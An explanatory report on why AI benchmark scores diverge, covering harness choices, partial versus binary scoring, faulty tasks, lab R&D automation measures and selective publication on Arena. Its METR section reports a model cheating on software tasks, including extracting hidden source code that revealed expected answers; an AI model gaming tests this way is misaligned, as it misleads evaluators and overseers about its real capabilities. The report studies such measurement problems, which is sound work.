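Different organisations reported very different MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, and the public record doesn't explain why. There is better evidence about why results differ for two of OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because their testers described what they did differently each time. The testers could defend each choice, but the resulting figures are not comparable.

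### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple grid-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the day OpenAI released it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, on the same set of games.

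The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that touching a red square opens a door. Its earlier reasoning is still available with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness it must write this down or risk having to work it out again.

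| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

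The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. At maximum effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but barely affects it with the Provider Adapter, where every score is close to 100%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and a footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as the technology site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The table therefore suggests an improvement of 92 points, although the improvement on the Standard harness was 55. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without this caveat.

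ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim the model was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

### The case for each figure

A common harness is better for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same interface and the same chance to keep notes. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

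But the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under unusual conditions. On the public games, retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

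A score from a developer's own harness is therefore a better guide to the results users may get, if their software uses the same settings, but it is a poor basis for ranking models. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, while the model's official score is 30.16%. Nobody has verified that run, and it may have used different games. If the result is right, Astra and Opus 5 are more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness but nearly tied when each uses a harness that suits it.

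ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result on its leaderboard, clearly labeled. This is better than publishing only one, since a customer may want to know both which model is stronger and how well a model can work in a finished product.

### Partial credit and finished tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer. In one task, the model must submit an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an email that arrives while it is working. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, introduced the benchmark in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The original version has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

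The benchmark checks an average of 27 points in each task and produces two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for improving agents, gives the formulas. If s_i is the model's score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

partial score = 100 × Σs_i / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

Suppose Heron attempts ten tasks, each with 20 equally weighted checkpoints. It passes 18 checkpoints in eight of the tasks and all 20 in the other two. Its partial score is 92%, but its binary score, which counts only finished tasks, is 20%. A rival that finishes five tasks and passes no checkpoints in the other five scores 50% on both measures, which puts it 42 points behind Heron on the partial score and 30 points ahead on the binary score.

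XLANG Lab added partial credit because a model that misses one final check gets the same binary score as a model that does nothing. Partial credit helps track progress, but the binary score matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, because a person still has to find the mistake in an expenses claim with the wrong amount.

In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, the best result in the paper. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for Astra, but this was a partial score. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so the gap is 18 points rather than 52. The two partial scores are still not directly comparable, because OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline (82, according to *RSIAgent*), while XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks in the June release. OpenAI's table does state the release, the subset and the scoring rule.

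Readers can't convert a partial score into a binary one. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, with Opus taking one action at a time, had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 49.3%, but their binary scores were 13.0% and 18.5%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0*, published by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its binary score from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is only one task out of 108, but a reader who saw only the partial score would conclude that the model had clearly improved.

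The choice of headline measure also varies between publishers. Epoch AI charts the binary score, while OpenAI's launch table gives only the partial one.

### Five results for Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's table puts Astra 2.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. That lead is smaller than the differences between Opus 5's own published scores:

| Where the score appears | Partial | Binary | Conditions |
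|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table | 70.2% | Not given | August release, offline tasks, official settings |
| Anthropic's earlier result | 70.6% | Not given | Average of five runs |
| Anthropic's September table | 75.4% | 39.6% | August release, modified tasks and grading |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | 77.7% | 44.3% | Maximum effort, several actions at a time |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Maximum effort, several actions at a time |

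The 70.6% comes from a tracker run by Steel.dev, a software vendor. The 75.4% comes from a blog post by Vellum, another vendor, that reproduces Anthropic's table. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes no explanation of the nine-point difference between its two entries.

Scores for newer models have not settled the ranking. In late November 2026, Steel.dev listed partial scores of 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both on the offline tasks. Google reported the best of three runs, while OpenAI's launch table for Astra used the best result at any effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 77.9%, but on the modified tasks. Steel.dev warns against mixing results from different releases. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which could have provided an outside check, had no entry for Astra on 23 November.

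### Three ways to count cheating

METR's estimates for Sol differ even more, although they come from the same test runs. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon on its suite of software tasks, but detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

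METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (3 of 10), 50% if the tester discards those attempts (3 of 6), and 70% if cheating counts as success (7 of 10). These results could therefore put its time horizon below, at or above 16 hours, depending on how the tester counts cheating.

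METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This avoids rewarding a model for breaking the test, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats skill at exploiting a test as skill at the task. Discarding the attempts biases the score upward if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it removes attempts that would probably have failed. In Sol's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

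The choice of rule can change the ranking too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under METR's standard rule. If cheating counted as success, Sol's estimate would be far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It believes the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another harness might have produced different estimates. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

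A model can also get an undeserved score without breaking any rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to design an efficient sorting method. The best solution was already public, so the agent submitted it and got full marks. Its score is evidence that it could recall or find a solution, but not that it could design one.

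Shao and colleagues measure the effect of these shortcuts by subtracting the score on a task without the shortcut from the score on the same task with it. Where they could make this comparison, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases all involved a shortcut, so the figures don't show how much typical scores are inflated. Still, the size of the effect is a reason for testers to report which shortcuts were available, as well as any cheating they detected.

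### Faulty tasks and new releases

Sometimes the benchmark itself is at fault. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it had introduced in 2024. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave two of the problems as examples of unreliable grading. OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer programming tasks.

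Faulty tasks can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have tests that reject correct solutions. Model X solves 72 of the 80 sound tasks and passes none of the faulty ones. Model Y solves 68 of the sound tasks and passes eight of the faulty ones, perhaps because the expected answers were in its training data. Y scores higher on the full benchmark, 76% to 72%, but X scores higher on the sound tasks, 90% to 85%. A reader who has only the full-benchmark scores can't correct the ranking.

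Wang and colleagues built an AI auditor that looks for unclear instructions, broken test environments and unfair grading. In one example, the instructions are to "sort the records", but the test accepts only an order that isn't specified in them. The auditor found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 14.1% for coding and 41.5% for medicine. When Wang and colleagues removed the problematic tasks from SWE-bench Verified, models' average performance rose by 9.9% and some rankings changed.

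These figures are estimates. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly agreed with 91%. Agreement was higher for SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 findings from an audit that also examined records of models' attempts. Removing tasks that models often fail would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the removed tasks were faulty.

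Repairing a benchmark also makes its old and new scores hard to compare. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in September, according to OpenAI. In November, the highest score that Snorkel AI displayed for version 1.1 of the test was 46.9%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who overlooked the version number might conclude that the best models had become worse. To compare the two sets of scores, testers would have to run some of the same models on both versions, as METR did when it revised its time-horizon tasks.

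### What to publish with a score

The cases suggest a minimum set of details:

| Detail | The mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Benchmark release and subset | Comparing 82 tasks from August with 108 from June |
| Scoring rule | Comparing partial credit with finished tasks |
| Harness, including memory and tools | Attributing a 36-point effect of the harness to the model |
| Model version, effort setting and number of attempts | Comparing one model's best run with another's average |
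| Treatment of cheating and known shortcuts | Mistaking an exploit for skill at the task |
| Margin of error | Treating 11.3 hours as exact when the range is 5 to 40 |
| Cost | Assuming that a higher score was more expensive |
| Tester and date | Mistaking a developer's own result for an outside one |

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a similar list, which also includes a count of failures by cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi proposed it after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model in reports that had used different harnesses. The eight papers on agent benchmarks that they examined averaged 0.38 for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1, and none gave the cost of running the model. One person did all the scoring. The average doesn't apply to developers' reports, because the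 papers introduced benchmarks rather than models.

Developers could go further and publish the result of every attempt at every task, noting any cheating. They could identify the tasks by number to keep the questions private. Readers could then calculate both OSWorld scores, apply any of METR's three rules, or leave out tasks that later prove faulty. This would also make it harder for a developer to publish only the most flattering figure.

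By contrast, testers cannot calculate the effect of a harness from the results of a single run. They have to run the model again, as ARC Prize did with Astra. At maximum effort, the two runs cost about $43,000 in total, which is little for a leading developer but a serious expense for many independent researchers.

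## How laboratories measure AI's share of their own research

Forecasts that extend a past trend, such as Epoch AI's line of 14 index points a year, assume that AI research will continue at about the same pace. That assumption could fail if AI systems speed up the research. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 28 points in two years. If that rate doubled after the first year, the score would rise by 42 points, and the better models might then speed up research further.

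Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters have relied on proxies, such as training compute and time horizons, because they had little direct evidence of how much AI research AI systems could do. Developers published more of that evidence in 2026, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### What each company counts

Epoch AI divided AI research and development (R&D) into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run. It rated how far current AI automates each task on this scale:

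| Level | AI's role |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly does the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, under supervision |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

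Anthropic uses this scale in its R&D Automation Index, a prototype introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company examined Slack messages and other work records and had its own models rate the work. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The headline figure from the same ratings could therefore be over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level is used as the threshold.

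Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Work records may also be incomplete. If a researcher corrected Claude's plan in an unrecorded conversation, the rating could overstate Claude's contribution.

OpenAI made a yes-or-no claim. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a human-directed system that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate.

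OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures running time, so a failed eight-hour attempt counts as much as a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

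In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure covers the whole company, so it includes code for products that have little to do with AI research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. However, it cautions in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

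| Measure | Unit | Data | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Share of R&D work at level 4 | Anthropic's work records | Anthropic's models |
| Research intern | Reached or not reached | OpenAI's internal measurements, including records of agents' tasks | OpenAI, with help from an AI classifier |
| Code share | Share of new code | Google's code | Google, whose engineers accept or reject the code |

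### One project, three readings

Suppose Heron's developer starts a project to improve the model's medical score. The project needs 30 days of training runs and has ten tasks, each of which would take a researcher five days without AI. If nothing overlaps, the project would take 80 days.

The researchers give eight of the tasks to AI agents. The agents complete two from a short request and two more under close direction, and they do useful parts of the other four, which the researchers finish. The researchers alone choose the idea and decide whether to use the result. AI writes 9,000 of the project's 10,000 lines of code.

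| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | 9,000 of 10,000 lines | 90% |
| Success at the tasks given to agents | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Work that AI leads, if all tasks count equally | 2 of 10 | 20% |

None of these readings shows how much AI sped up the project. Suppose the two tasks that AI leads now take one day each, the six others it helps with take three days each, and the last two still take five days each. With 30 days of training runs, the project takes 60 days (2 + 18 + 10 + 30) instead of 80, so it is 1.33 times as fast.

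Even if AI did its eight tasks instantly, the other two and the training runs would still take 40 days, so the project would only be twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the total speed. Anthropic had this problem when Claude generated so much code that human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may matter more too.

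AI can also change which work a company does. For this reason, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless". If agents ran 100 extra experiments that no researcher would have bothered with, AI's share of the work would rise, but the project might not finish any sooner.

### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

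Anthropic also assesses directly whether AI has doubled the speed of its research. In its public risk report of August 2026, it reported that AI had sped up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). This is compatible with the index for the same month, since AI could collaborate on over 90% of the work without halving the time it took.

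Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Brinsa writes that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

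METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

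Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

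Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

AI may account for only part of a doubling in pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 1), but the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already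 crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

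### Staff estimates and real tasks

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

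Researchers disagree about how much a boost to staff productivity speeds up overall research progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity boost about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Ten times a fourfold boost would be a fortyfold boost, whereas Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if AI had the effect of making staff work about five times as fast. Because these estimates differ so much, a survey of employees can't settle whether research has doubled in speed, even if every employee answers accurately.

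Other critics think forecasts overstate what AI can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than in published forecasts. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released the same detail, so his argument doesn't refute METR's estimate. But it is a good reason not to assume that faster progress on well-defined tasks extends to messier ones.

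### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aims to build the research intern by September 2026 and an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Outsiders therefore knew about both targets in advance, which was not true of OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4.

The target is less clear than the date. *Research acceleration* describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports a more ambitious idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist: "a whole research lab in a data center". A system that contributed one useful improvement a month might fit the first description but not the second.

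In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't specify how many projects the system must complete, how much help it may have or who will judge the result. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had reached the intern goal, and announced this in the month it had named. The assessment may be accurate, but a developer that judges its own loosely defined target has some freedom to decide when it has succeeded.

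A target also differs from a forecast, which states what the developer thinks will happen and how likely it is. A developer might set a target it expects to miss because it wants its staff to aim high. The Information described Pachocki's dates as a prediction, while OpenAI now calls the first one a goal.

OpenAI could add a forecast to the target. For example, it could give a 60% chance that its system will complete at least 10 of 20 two-month research projects without help by 31 March 2028. Outside researchers would choose the projects and judge the results. If the system completed eight, everyone could agree that the event hadn't happened. One miss wouldn't prove that 60% was unreasonable, but several such forecasts would show whether OpenAI tended to be overconfident.

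### Proposals for a common measure

OpenAI thinks developers should have to track publicly how close they are to building AI that improves itself, and Anthropic suggests that other laboratories should regularly publish figures comparable to its own. Epoch AI hopes its task list will provide a common vocabulary for model cards.

Anthropic and OpenAI both draw on Epoch AI's work, but in different ways. Anthropic reports a share of work on the scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI sorts the tokens that its coding agents use into Epoch AI's task categories, and finds that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of their output. A short plan can determine months of work, so a task's share of tokens may be a poor measure of its importance. To make their figures comparable, the companies would have to weight tasks the same way and let the same outside graders rate a sample from each. Epoch AI calls its own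 ratings "quite subjective", and warns that a list based on human work could miss progress if AI does research differently.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This would measure what research produces, whether people or AI do it. The logarithm of perplexity is the same kind of loss that OpenAI predicted for GPT-4. On OpenAI's main test set, this logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

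A shared measure of loss would help reveal an acceleration in pretraining, but it would miss gains from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart despite being almost three years apart. A regulator who had tracked only this measure would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models.

Different companies' losses also aren't directly comparable, because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 72. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.90. Developers could avoid this problem by testing on the same hidden text and reporting the loss per character.

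An experiment that randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI could measure its effect on working speed more directly. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It started a second experiment that August with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long they had spent on each task.

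## Private testing, selective publication and the incentives behind them

A developer that tests several versions of a model can choose which result to publish. The published score may be accurate, but readers can't judge it properly without knowing what the developer left out. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

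Visitors to the site enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

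### Private variants on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that developers could test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, see the scores privately, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate vision ranking, which brought its total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

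The team couldn't see the private scores, so it has good evidence that Meta tested many variants but only infers that Meta published the highest-scoring one. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than its rivals.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

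Even if ten variants are equally good, their scores will differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. The highest score probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level on average:

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess in points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
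|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The first few extra variants add the most. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about two.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operator that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not show a real difference. The 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. If the margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11, and two such scores differ by 12 points on average. But a developer that always kept the higher of the two would still gain about six points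 on average without improving its model.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary reports about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. Its own analysis found that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A score based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14 points.

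Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. If the variants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10, the top scorer of ten will score about 28 points above the average variant, with about 19 of those points due to ability and 9 to luck. Arena is therefore right that private testing helps developers find their best models, and Singh and colleagues are right that it inflates the scores. A rival that enters only one variant, chosen without this feedback, gets neither the improvement in ability nor the inflated score.

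Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. The bias does shrink, but slowly if the old votes still count. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original error remains. Arena could remove the bias at once by calculating the public score only from votes cast after release. It made a similar change in July 2026, when, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. It didn't give a reason.

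Private testing also gives developers users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the benefit, they trained a model with and without Arena data. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment shows that training on similar requests helps on a similar test, but not how many points it would add on Arena itself.

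### The Llama 4 entry

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta's public entry for Llama 4 took second place on the leaderboard. The entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. The standard version, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place gap may exaggerate the difference in quality.

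The two entries were different models, so luck in choosing among 27 scores doesn't explain this fall. Publishing every private score would show how Meta chose its entry, but readers would also need to know that they couldn't download the model with that score.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its Arena entry, and Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models. Meta said it experimented with many versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operator replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

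Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account supports the criticism, but he may not have seen the decisions himself.

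### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy or favouring large developers. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena could handle. It said large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

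Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them. The rules in the right-hand column come from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer, which can withdraw a model during testing |
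| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number; developers can test several if Arena has capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

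LMArena changed its rules gradually. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to provide the list of retired models from June 2025. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. The current policy commits it to releasing only a fraction of Arena's data. Under the September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), a privately tested model's score is "preliminary" after release until the model has enough new votes.

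By April 2026, a developer could also get a score at launch by giving the public early access to its model on Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if they differ. This rule addresses the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4.

The rules still don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried. A reader who knew that number and the margin of error could estimate how much luck had raised the score. Without it, readers can't tell whether a score came from a first attempt or was the best of 27.

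Arena has commercial reasons to keep developers happy. The Next Web (2026) reports that its revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. Neither report suggests that customers can buy a better score, but a rule that made every private result public could make Arena's testing less attractive to them.

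### Why silence should count as bad news

Economic theory gives one reason to expect developers to publish even mediocre results. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers would interpret silence as bad news. Smith explains this argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, along with later models of why firms stay silent anyway.

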